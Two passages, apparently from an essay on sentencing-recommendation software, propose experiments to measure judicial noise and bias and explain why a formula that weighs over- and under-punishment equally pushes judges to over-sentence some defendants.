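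A court could have several judges sentence from the same sample of full files, without seeing any recommendation. The spread of sentences for each file would measure the noise. Differences in the average sentence between files that give the program identical inputs would show what the program misses. The averages would still contain any prejudice that the judges share, so the sample should include pairs of files that differ only in the defendant's race or sex. The court could then randomly assign courthouses to show judges a single number, a range, or a recommendation only after they have recorded a provisional sentence, and compare the gaps between judges and the sentences in cases like B's.

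With a standard deviation of 3 months, the formula has judges move 80% of the way, which gives people like B about 4.6 months on average when they deserve 1. This happens because the formula counts a month too many in prison as no worse than a month too few. A legislature that thinks undeserved punishment is worse than undeserved leniency would want judges to give the recommendation less weight in cases like B's, but no measurement of judges could show how much less.
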